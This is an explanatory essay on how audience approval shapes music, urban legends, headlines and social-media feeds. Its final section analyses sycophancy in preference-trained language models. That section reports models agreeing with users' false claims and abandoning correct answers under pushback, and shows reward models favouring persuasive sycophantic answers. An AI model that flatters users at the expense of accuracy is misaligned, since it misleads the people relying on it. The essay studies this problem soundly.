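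The researchers also let some loops breed without any human choice. New Atlas reports that by the hundredth generation, the selected loops had much clearer chords and more complex rhythms than the unselected ones. This rules out the possibility that the program's mixing and mutation would have produced music by themselves.

The loops' appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations and then levelled off. According to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*, the researchers estimated which combination of chord clarity and rhythmic complexity listeners would like most, and found that the loops had not reached it. Using the Price equation, MacCallum and colleagues attributed the plateau mostly to a loss of fidelity in copying. For example, if the chosen parents score 0.3 points above average but their offspring score 0.3 points below the parents, the gain and loss cancel,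 and the music stops improving even though listeners choose as carefully as before. According to the BEACON Center's summary, the biologist Chris Adami suggested that the program probably separated chords and rhythms that worked well together when it mixed two parents.

DarwinTunes is good evidence that approval can produce what people want. Thousands of hasty ratings turned noise into music without a composer. But it was an easy case, because the listeners wanted pleasant loops and their ratings measured how pleasant the loops were. A news reader may also want to be well informed, which a click doesn't measure. Claidière and colleagues add that the program's designers had made mutation rare and random, which gave selection a larger role than it has among real musicians. The experiment therefore shows that listeners' choices can create music, but not how much existing music came about that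 way.

### Hits and luck

Most audiences can see what other people have chosen. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested how much difference this makes. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers. Participants could play a song, rate it and then download it. About a fifth saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest among eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Download counts started at zero in every world.

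Unlike the fox experiment, this one had several populations, the eight worlds, that started out alike and developed separately. In every world, downloads were spread more unequally across songs than among people who couldn't see others' choices. Which songs became hits also differed between worlds. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among the people who chose alone. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

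Inequality and unpredictability both increased in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. The list made popularity more obvious, but it also made the leading songs easier to find, so trust in other people's taste doesn't fully explain the increases. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers showed the songs' popularity in reverse. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

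Luck can therefore make a trait common. If a slow song becomes a hit because it happened to get a few early downloads, other bands may imitate it, and slow songs will spread even though listeners don't care about tempo. Evidence that audiences reward a trait has to come from many separate contests, so that a few lucky hits can't decide the result.

### Disgusting stories

In *Emotional Selection in Memes*, Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001) looked for such evidence in urban legends, which people tell as true. Folklorists had often explained these stories by the lessons they teach about society. Heath and colleagues suspected that many of them survive because they provoke an emotion that most people share. They studied disgust because its appeal is less obvious than that of fear or joy.

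In one study, 63 students rated 112 legends, 76 of which had a disgusting element, and said whether they would pass them on. The students preferred stories that were interesting, surprising and plausible. Disgust also made a story more attractive, but only after the researchers adjusted for other qualities, such as plausibility. A moral or practical information made no difference.

The second experiment varied disgust directly. The researchers chose 12 legends at random and wrote three versions of each. In the mildest version of one legend, a man notices a bad smell and finds a dead rat in his drink before he swallows any. In the middle version he drinks the liquid, and in the most disgusting he also swallows pieces of the rat. Each of 42 students read all 12 stories at one level of disgust. On a seven-point scale, willingness to pass a story on was 0.71 points higher for the most disgusting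 versions than for the mildest. The middle versions scored no higher than the mildest. The most disgusting version had a higher average score than the mildest for 10 of the 12 legends.

Plausibility declined at the same time. Students were more willing to pass on stories they found plausible, but they most wanted to tell the most disgusting versions, which were also the least plausible. Selection for disgust outweighed selection for plausibility, as in Walsh's crop example. Audiences can therefore prefer believable stories and still end up with less believable ones.

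Students may not do what they say they would, so the third study counted how many of ten websites about urban legends carried each of the 76 disgusting stories. The researchers identified seven sources of disgust, such as contact with rats or eating something contaminated. Each additional source in a story raised the story's chance of appearing on another site by about 20%. But collectors of legends may especially like grotesque stories, and every story in this sample was at least somewhat disgusting, so the result doesn't show that disgusting legends spread more widely than funny or frightening ones.

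The researchers also had trouble making many of the stories more disgusting. For half of the 12 legends, they used the version already in circulation as the most disgusting one. One would expect this if earlier tellers had been selecting for disgust, or adding it, for years.

### Negative headlines

Upworthy, a website that became famous for emotional headlines, tested which headlines its readers clicked on. Its editors commonly wrote 25 for a story, and the site randomly showed the most promising ones to different visitors. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these trials from 2013 to 2015, with 53,699 headlines, 205 million showings and about 2.8 million clicks. Because each trial compared headlines for the same story, the results can't be explained simply by bad news being more important than good news.

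In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are small effects. Readers clicked the average headline 1.39% of the time, so an extra negative word added about three clicks per 10,000 showings.

Random assignment meant that similar readers saw each headline, but the headlines may have differed in more than tone. An editor who replaces a cheerful word with a gloomy one may also make the headline more specific or more mysterious. The word-counting program also misclassified some words. In one trial, it scored a friendly swear word as negative and the "kind" in "kind of important" as positive. The main result held with two other word lists, so such errors probably don't explain it.

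A small preference can have a larger effect if writers learn from it. Robertson and colleagues estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in the proportion of negative words raises the odds of a click by 1.5%. Suppose an editor tests four headlines whose click rates typically differ from their average by a quarter. The best of four has a selection intensity of 1.03, so choosing the winner raises negativity by about

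1.03 × 0.015/0.25 = 0.06 standard deviations

Nobody would notice that. But if writers modelled each new batch of headlines on the last winner, and the headlines stayed as varied as before, negativity would rise by one standard deviation in about 16 rounds. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* points out that journalists also have a reason to write more negative articles if people are more likely to share them.

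Editors don't have to write whatever gets the most clicks. Upworthy promoted itself as a source of positive news, and its headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones. Readers seem to have tired of its style, since later headlines drew fewer clicks than early ones.

### Low-quality news on seven platforms

A social media post's success depends on its audience, who posted it and often a ranking algorithm, which decides what users see first. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) tried to separate these influences in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*. They collected 10,966,502 posts that linked to news sites, mostly from January 2024, on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. They measured quality using combined ratings of 11,520 websites by fact-checkers, journalists and academics, and engagement as the sum of likes and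 reshares.

Mosleh and colleagues found that on all seven platforms they studied, people got more engagement when they linked to lower-quality sites. The gap in engagement between the lowest- and highest-quality sites was about 7%. The study compared each user's posts only with other posts by the same user, which removes differences in follower numbers, fame and general writing skill. Without this step, a gossip site linked by a celebrity with a million followers would appear more popular than Reuters linked by a librarian with 50, whatever readers thought of either site.

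Audiences can favour low-quality sources even without a ranking algorithm. Comparing one user's posts can't establish this, because an algorithm might be promoting the posts that link to such sources. But Mastodon shows posts in chronological order, and the preference for low-quality sources was particularly strong there, although users still influence what others see by choosing which posts to reshare. On X, the only platform with figures for views, low-quality links were also seen more often, but this effect was only a fifth as large as the effect on engagement, so greater exposure can't fully explain the extra likes and reshares.

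The result may have other explanations, such as users writing livelier comments when they link to sensational sites. The ratings also apply to whole websites, so a careless article in a good newspaper still counts as high quality. The study had no data from Facebook, YouTube or TikTok. People who link only to sources of similar quality hardly affect the result.

Good news sources can still get most of the engagement despite the 7% gap, because people may post far more links to them. If a user posts 100 links to good sites that get 10 likes or reshares each, and 10 links to bad sites that get 10.7 each, the good sites receive 1,000 in all and the bad ones 107. In Mosleh and colleagues' data, high-quality news was far more common and drew far more total engagement. *Cracking Open the News Feed* (Guess, Aslett and colleagues, 2021) found that people on Facebook shared articles from credible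 sources over five times as often as articles from low-credibility ones, and viewed them over seven times as often.

The gap came more from weak engagement with a few famous outlets, such as the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and Reuters, than from any apparent fondness for disreputable sites. Paywalls didn't explain it. Followers may already have seen these outlets' main stories elsewhere, in which case a link to one would add little, however reliable it was.

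### Traits that recur and traits that don't

Strong emotion helps stories survive in memory as well as in conversation. Stubbersfield had 120 people read urban legends and recall them in chains of three, where each person after the first read the previous person's version. Highly emotional legends stayed more accurate than mild ones, whether the emotion was positive or negative. Emotional stories may therefore reach listeners more often partly because tellers forget the others.

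Which emotion succeeds depends on what the audience has to do. Robertson and colleagues found that several of their effects differed from those in earlier research on sharing.

| Trait | Clicking on Upworthy headlines | Sharing or retelling |
|---|---|---|
| Negative tone | More clicks | More sharing of news articles |
| Sadness | More clicks | More sharing in earlier research |
| Fear | Fewer clicks | More sharing in earlier research |
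| Anger | No clear effect | More sharing in earlier research |
| Moral language | Fewer clicks | Wider spread in earlier research |
| Joy | Fewer clicks | More willingness to retell legends |
| Disgust | No reliable measure | More willingness to retell legends |

Sharing an article tells other people something about the person who shares it, while clicking on it is private. Robertson and colleagues suggest that this explains why fear and anger affect clicks and shares differently. Someone may skip an angry article when reading alone but share one to show which side they are on. If so, counting clicks would encourage different side traits in articles than counting shares would, even with the same audience.

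The preference for negative material has limits. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* cites evidence that positive emotion is more common than negative emotion on Twitter. *Cross-Cultural Differences in Emotional Selection on Transmission of Information* (2016) notes that the research establishing the disgust effect used American participants, so the effect may vary between cultures.

Mosleh and colleagues found that conservative news got more engagement on conservative platforms and liberal news on liberal ones, with no overall advantage for either. Low-quality sources, however, had an advantage on every platform. Readers probably don't seek out unreliable sites, and few would know a site's rating. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that readers respond to novelty, negativity or moralising, which unreliable sites may offer more of. Low quality would then be a correlated response, like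 the implausibility of the most disgusting legends, and reliable outlets could close some of the gap by making accurate stories more interesting.

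## Does engagement match what users say they want?

A social media platform's ranking algorithm predicts how a user would react to each available post and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. According to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Twitter (now X) was predicting ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. A post's score is a weighted sum of these predictions:

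score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + w₁₀P₁₀

Each P is the probability that the user will react in a certain way, and each w is a weight that the company chooses. Twitter published some of its weights in 2023. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reported an early reading in which a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets, or 54 likes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out that companies often change such weights and that Twitter soon updated the file. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) puts the weight of a reply at up to 27 times that of a like.

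Suppose a user would be glad to see a friend's holiday photos and would rather not see a politician's insult. The user has a 10% chance of liking the photos and a 0.2% chance of replying to them. For the insult, both chances are 2%. If a like counts as 1 and a reply as 27, the scores are

photos: 0.10 + 27 × 0.002 = 0.154

insult: 0.02 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.56

The insult ranks higher, and would whenever a reply counted for more than about 4.4 likes. The system may also subtract points for posts the user is likely to reject, for example by clicking "not interested", but people rarely click such buttons. If the insult had a 0.3% chance of rejection and the photos had none, a rejection would have to count as minus 135 likes to put the photos first. The system could produce this unwanted order even if every prediction were accurate, because its weights treat an angry reply as strong evidence that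 the user wants more.

### The Twitter audit

Milli and colleagues tested how far Twitter's ranking matched what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then judged all the tweets in random order, saying which emotions the author expressed, which emotions the tweet aroused, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was and whether it was hostile to the author's political opponents.

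Angry tweets might get a lot of engagement simply because many people choose to follow angry accounts. Comparing a person's ranked and chronological timelines at the same moment shows what the ranking adds to those choices.

| Outcome | Ranked timeline compared with chronological, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
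| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by readers, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Hostility was common even in the chronological timeline, where it appeared in 38% of political tweets, compared with 46% in the ranked one. Readers of the ranked tweets also felt slightly sadder, more anxious and happier, so the algorithm seems to have favoured tweets that aroused feelings of any kind.

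The last two rows of the table are the most direct evidence on whether engagement matches users' considered judgement. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall but were less keen on the political ones, so they probably preferred the algorithm's non-political tweets to those in the chronological timeline. Twitter's internal experiments had found that ranking increased time spent on the platform. Time spent was therefore a poor guide to how much users valued the political tweets, though not necessarily the rest.

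The effects on anger and hostility are unlikely to be statistical accidents, since they remained significant after correction for 26 tests. Using GPT-4, a language model, to judge the tweets gave similar results. But the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating tweets one by one is quite different from scrolling past them. The algorithm also influences the chronological timeline, because people often follow accounts that the ranked timeline has shown them. This could make the two timelines look more alike.

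### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline based on users' answers. For each user, they gave each of about 20 tweets a score of 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want more, then kept the top ten. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this timeline contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility, and more happiness.

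The new timeline showed users fewer attacks on their own political side but about as many on the other. Partisanship fell almost entirely because users saw fewer tweets from their opponents. Twitter's ranking, by contrast, had raised the other side's share of political tweets from 11% to 16%. The new timeline also didn't significantly improve readers' opinions of the other side compared with Twitter's ranking.

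People may therefore want less contact with their political opponents on reflection than their engagement suggests. Milli and colleagues contrast this with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues. In that study, ranking by engagement favoured posts from people of the user's own race or religion, and ranking by stated preference reduced this bias. Reflection may weaken some group loyalties, such as those based on race or religion, but not political ones.

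When tweets tied on users' ratings, putting the less hostile ones first greatly reduced hostility without showing users more tweets from their own side. But the simulation could choose only from tweets already in the two timelines, about half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. A real platform could search a much larger supply for civil posts from the other side. It would also give people a reason to write more of them, which a simulation of one moment can't capture.

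### Later audits of X

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data to see which accounts gained from ranking. Right-leaning accounts gained, even in Democrats' timelines. Accounts also gained if they posted more agitating material or if Elon Musk, who had recently bought the company, replied to or retweeted them. When the researchers adjusted for these factors and for whether an account was verified, the advantage of right-leaning accounts disappeared. That advantage therefore looks like a correlated response, with the ranking favouring agitation and attention from Musk rather than conservative views themselves. The study was descriptive, so it can't show why Musk's attention went with greater visibility. In a politically balanced subset of 376 participants, Musk's own account appeared in 94 chronological timelines and 179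 ranked ones.

Epstein and colleagues compared X's feed with users' personal values. In September and October 2024, they surveyed 715 American users about 19 values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Users mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30 between a user's values and those in the accounts' posts. But users' values correlated at −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted. The algorithm tended to promote posts expressing tradition, obedience to rules and concern for security, and to demote posts expressing caring and dependability.

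The mismatch was larger for Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04. In a replication, the figure was −0.20 for Democrats and slightly positive for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain much of the mismatch. The values in posts that people liked or reposted correlated with their own at between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but if each counted as 27 likes and every other action as one, they would carry about two-thirds of the total weight. People who replied to posts because they disagreed with them would then see more posts they disagreed with.

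This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The analysis of users' own engagement covered 961 actions by 149 people, so it probably included only about 65 replies, and nobody has tested the mechanism experimentally. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* overstates the findings when it says that people engage more with content they disagree with, because the likes and reposts in the study suggest the opposite.

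The values a post expresses are also an imperfect measure of whether someone wants to read it. A person who cares deeply about kindness can use X for football scores. Asking people about individual tweets, as Milli and colleagues did, is therefore the better test of whether a feed shows people what they want. The values study is more useful for finding out which kinds of post the ranking promotes.

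*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) followed people over time, which neither of the studies above did. It randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved their opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on their wellbeing or their hostility to the other party.

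The immediate effect that Milli and colleagues found on readers' opinions may therefore fade, or be too small to change a person's general attitude. The extra engagement did not detectably improve wellbeing, though seven weeks may be too short for even a very good feed to change life satisfaction much.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effects on opinion. The ranked feed had led some users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after returning to the chronological feed, which Gauthier and colleagues think partly explains the result. An algorithm can therefore affect the deliberate choices that researchers use to judge it.

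### Why more use can mean less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a gap between engagement and satisfaction could arise even if a company cared only about its users' happiness, and not about the advertising money it earns when people stay longer. The paper compares the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it to be kind, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

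In their model, a user looks at one post after another. With probability p, a post appeals to the user's impulses, and the user moves on to the next without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the user decides on reflection. Each post has an average value v until the user has had enough, and after each post there is a probability q that the user still wants more. Looking at a post also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. On average,

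posts seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the posts the user wanted to see. The second covers the posts the user sees on impulse after having had enough, which take up time and bring no benefit. Someone who expects a negative net benefit stays away.

Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and the company makes its posts steadily harder to resist:

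| Probability p that a post appeals to impulse | Average posts seen | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement nearly triples while the benefit to the user falls by 90%. Then the user quits, just as people suddenly delete an app they have been using for hours a day. Until then, a company that tracked only the number of posts seen would think it was doing better and better.

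More use can also mean more benefit. If p stays at zero and q rises from 0.8 to 0.9, because the posts hold the user's considered interest for longer, the user sees an average of ten posts instead of five and the benefit doubles to 20. The company could get the same average visit length by leaving q at 0.8 and raising p to 0.83, but that would cut the benefit to 5.

Tempting posts may also be better posts. Suppose v rises from 3 to 4 as p rises from 0 to 1. The benefit to users then grows until p reaches about 0.55, so up to that point a company that pursues engagement also helps its users. Beyond that point, engagement keeps rising while the benefit falls. Engagement peaks at a p of about 0.94, where the benefit is zero.

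Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, the most engaging content can be worse for users than the best available content for only two reasons. Either it is harder to resist, or it keeps people interested for longer but gives them less value per post, like a series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. The second reason can apply even to users with perfect self-control.

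The model makes the strong assumptions that what a person wants on reflection is what they really want, and that a feed doesn't change their tastes. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody can observe p or q directly. The model is most useful for explaining why we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a feed is good for its users.

### Changing the signal

Companies have repeatedly changed which behaviour they reward. In 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that people spent longer watching over those that merely attracted clicks. This made misleading titles less rewarding, because a viewer who feels cheated soon leaves. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, irresistible videos also keep people watching for a long time. YouTube later added surveys asking viewers how satisfied they were. Facebook made a similar correction, according to internal documents that became public in 2021. From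 2017 it counted an emoji reaction, even an angry face, as five likes. By 2020 it had reduced the weight of the angry face to zero.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, says in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that predicted replies had been the largest cause of users seeing "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger. X therefore multiplied the weight of a predicted reply by 15 if a friend had written the post. Bier says this reduced ragebait about tenfold, though outsiders can't easily check the figure. In the holiday photos example, the change would raise the friend's score from 0.154 to 0.91, above the insult's 0.56. A reply to a friend is usually part of a conversation, so it is better evidence that the user wants more.

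Many companies also train models to predict how users would answer a survey question such as "How interested are you in this post?", and include the predictions in the ranking. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop with 18 experts from seven major platforms, which concluded that this can make users more likely to keep using a platform. Engagement still has the most influence on rankings, partly because companies have far more data on it. Lerman adds in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) that quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements. A system that learns from behaviour therefore tends to learn more about people's impulses than about what they would prefer on reflection.

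### The case for trusting choices

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say. Someone may say in a survey that they want long reports on foreign policy, then skip every one. Their answer may reflect who they would like to be or how they would like the researcher to see them. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults found feeds based on their stated preferences more satisfying and more "socially appropriate". The second judgement could reflect their values or a wish to look good.

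People's choices also reveal things that surveys would miss. Few people could list every subject that interests them, but their reading history gives a fair idea. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings made consumers substantially better off than a standard bestseller list did, although some gained much more than others.

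A feed that matches people's stated values may not serve the public either. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could create "value echo chambers", though he suspected that many people want to see a range of views. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested controls that let users choose how much weight to give different values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users could shape their feeds to match their values, and the resulting feeds differed greatly from engagement-based ones. This shows that the controls work but doesn't show that people benefit from using them, because a feed can match someone's values without making their life better.

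These are good reasons for using behaviour as evidence, but not for treating every kind of behaviour alike. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more. Yet they felt their time had been less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

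Paying for a service and returning to it are also choices, provided people do as they said they would. The experiment therefore suggests that the conflict is partly between quick choices and slower ones, not only between what people do and what they say. A company could learn something about users' considered judgement from their behaviour by giving more weight to whether they subscribe or return after a week than to whether they watch one more video. These signals are still imperfect, because people also return to habits they regret.

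### When engagement is a fair guide

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit if no post is very hard to resist and all posts are of roughly equal value. A recipe search may come close to meeting these conditions, since people usually stop once they have found a good recipe, but an endless feed of short videos probably doesn't. The type of engagement also matters. Reposting something to friends usually involves some endorsement, whereas people reply both to posts they love and to posts they can't stand.

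Companies can check whether these conditions hold by asking a small sample of users how satisfied they were after each visit and comparing the answers with how long the visits lasted. If satisfaction keeps rising with the length of a visit, engagement is probably a reasonable guide. If it rises and then falls, the content is valuable but too hard to leave, and the company should stop rewarding extra time beyond that point. Companies may need to run this check separately for different subjects, because in the audits Twitter's ranking did slightly better than a chronological timeline overall but worse on politics.

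## Why preference-trained models agree too readily

People often rate a chatbot's answer as quickly as they react to a social media post, and the answer that pleases them may not be the one they would want on reflection. Sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound advice, is probably the best-studied side effect of preference training. It takes several forms.

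A model may agree with a user's factual mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave AI models a poem by John Donne and said it was by Sylvia Plath. The models often analysed it as Plath's, even though they could identify Donne as the author.

A model may also drop a correct answer because the user objects. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, then switched to India when the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

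Flattery in personal advice is harder to measure because there is no correct answer to check against. The ELEPHANT benchmark uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. A model counts as sycophantic if it excuses someone the forum's readers blamed, or if, given each side's account of the same quarrel, it tells both people they did nothing wrong.

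Agreement is often the right response, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore count agreement as sycophancy only when a model endorses something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted.

### What raters reward

Cotra suggested in 2021 that training on human approval could produce sycophants. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants, all now obsolete, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found sycophancy in every one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when a user challenged it. Suggesting a wrong answer to Llama 2 reduced its accuracy by up to 27%.

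To see whether raters had encouraged this, the team took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The team then fitted

P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))]

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does. Each α is the weight of that feature in raters' choices. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the gap between the two scores split into one part per feature.

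The formula predicted 71.3% of raters' choices in pairs the team had set aside, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. Each weight describes the effect of one feature when the other 22 are equal, so the result suggests that raters rewarded agreement directly, and not only because agreeable answers were more relevant or empathetic. This inference assumes that GPT-4 labelled the features well and that the list left out nothing important.

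Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta found a modest preference for agreement in HH-RLHF and two other datasets. A language model graded each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
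|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users comparing two answers | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of this preference was reasonable, because the gap was often largest where the user was right. A model could still learn from such data that agreement is generally rewarded. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is more worrying. It fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people who judge answers to their own questions will reward sycophancy more than independent raters do, because they may share the mistake in the question. But the datasets differ in so many ways that the comparison supports the conjecture only weakly.

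Raters may also choose a sycophantic answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 popular misconceptions and paired truthful answers with persuasive sycophantic ones, each the best of 4,096 attempts. Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions, so they had no reason to feel flattered, and some of their choices were probably mistakes.

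Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers made models less likely to accept users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes about poems. During reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and became more likely to praise arguments the user liked. It was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

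### When optimisation increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues explain how the same training method can increase sycophancy on some prompts and reduce it on others. They start with the model before preference training and a prompt in which the user reveals a false belief. The model agrees with the user in some of its possible answers and corrects the user in the rest. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. The formula for the ideal result of preference training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/τ) and rescales the results to add up to one. The probability of agreement therefore changes by

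ΔA = Cov(A, exp(r/τ)) / E[exp(r/τ)]

where the covariance and the average E are taken over the starting model's answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive.

If optimisation is weak, exp(r/τ) is close to 1 + r/τ, and the rule becomes

ΔA ≈ Cov(A, r)/τ = p(1 − p)(r̄₁ − r̄₀)/τ

Here p is the starting probability of agreement, r̄₁ is the average reward of the agreeing answers and r̄₀ is the average reward of the correcting ones. Weak optimisation therefore increases sycophancy if agreeing answers have the higher average reward, which is called the mean-gap condition. The size of the change also depends on the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 if the model starts out agreeing half the time but only about 0.02 if it agrees 2% of the time. A model that firmly rejects a misconception therefore changes little at first.

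### Four candidate answers

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that they think it does. The starting model gives four answers with equal probability:

| Answer | A | Reward | Probability at start | At τ = 1 | At τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm agreement | 1 | 1.0 | 25% | 31% | 27% |
| Plain agreement | 1 | 0.8 | 25% | 26% | 12% |
| Careful correction | 0 | 1.2 | 25% | 38% | 61% |
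| Blunt correction | 0 | −1.0 | 25% | 4% | 0% |
| Either agreement | | | 50% | 57% | 39% |

The agreeing answers have an average reward of 0.9, while the corrections average 0.1 because raters strongly dislike the blunt correction. The mean gap is 0.8, so weak optimisation makes agreement more common. At τ = 10, for example, the approximate rule gives a rise of 0.25 × 0.8/10, or 2 percentage points, and the exact rise is 1.8 points.

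At τ = 1, the values of exp(r/τ) are 2.72, 2.23, 3.32 and 0.37, with an average of 2.16. Dividing each by the average gives 1.26, 1.03, 1.54 and 0.17. The covariance of these numbers with A is

(1.26 + 1.03)/4 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.07

which is the rise from 50% to 57%.

Stronger optimisation reverses the trend. At τ = 0.25, the careful correction's small lead in reward over warm agreement has much more effect, and agreement falls to 39%. If the best-rewarded answer had instead been a charming falsehood, strong optimisation would have favoured it even if corrections scored better on average. The average reward therefore predicts the direction of change only when optimisation is fairly weak.

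This calculation has the same form as the one for selection in animals. The numbers 1.26, 1.03, 1.54 and 0.17 are relative fitnesses, w, and the covariance is the selection term of the Price equation with A as the trait. The transmission term is zero because the ideal solution makes answers more or less common without altering them.

The approximate rule also matches the breeders' formula for a correlated response, CRy = i · hx · hy · rA · σy. The covariance between the animals' breeding values for x and y is rA · hxσx · hyσy, so the formula can be rewritten as

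CRy = (i/σx) × Cov(breeding value for x, breeding value for y)

In breeding, i/σx measures the strength of selection, as 1/τ does in preference training. Preference training doesn't require breeding values because it directly raises the probability of the rewarded answer.

### From raters' choices to behaviour

The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Counting which kind wins more often isn't enough to predict it. Suppose nine-tenths of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other tenth are so crude that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall. But Bradley-Terry scores depend on log-odds, the logarithm of wins divided by losses, which average

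0.9 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99) = −0.09

The reward model therefore scores agreement slightly lower on average, and weak optimisation reduces it.

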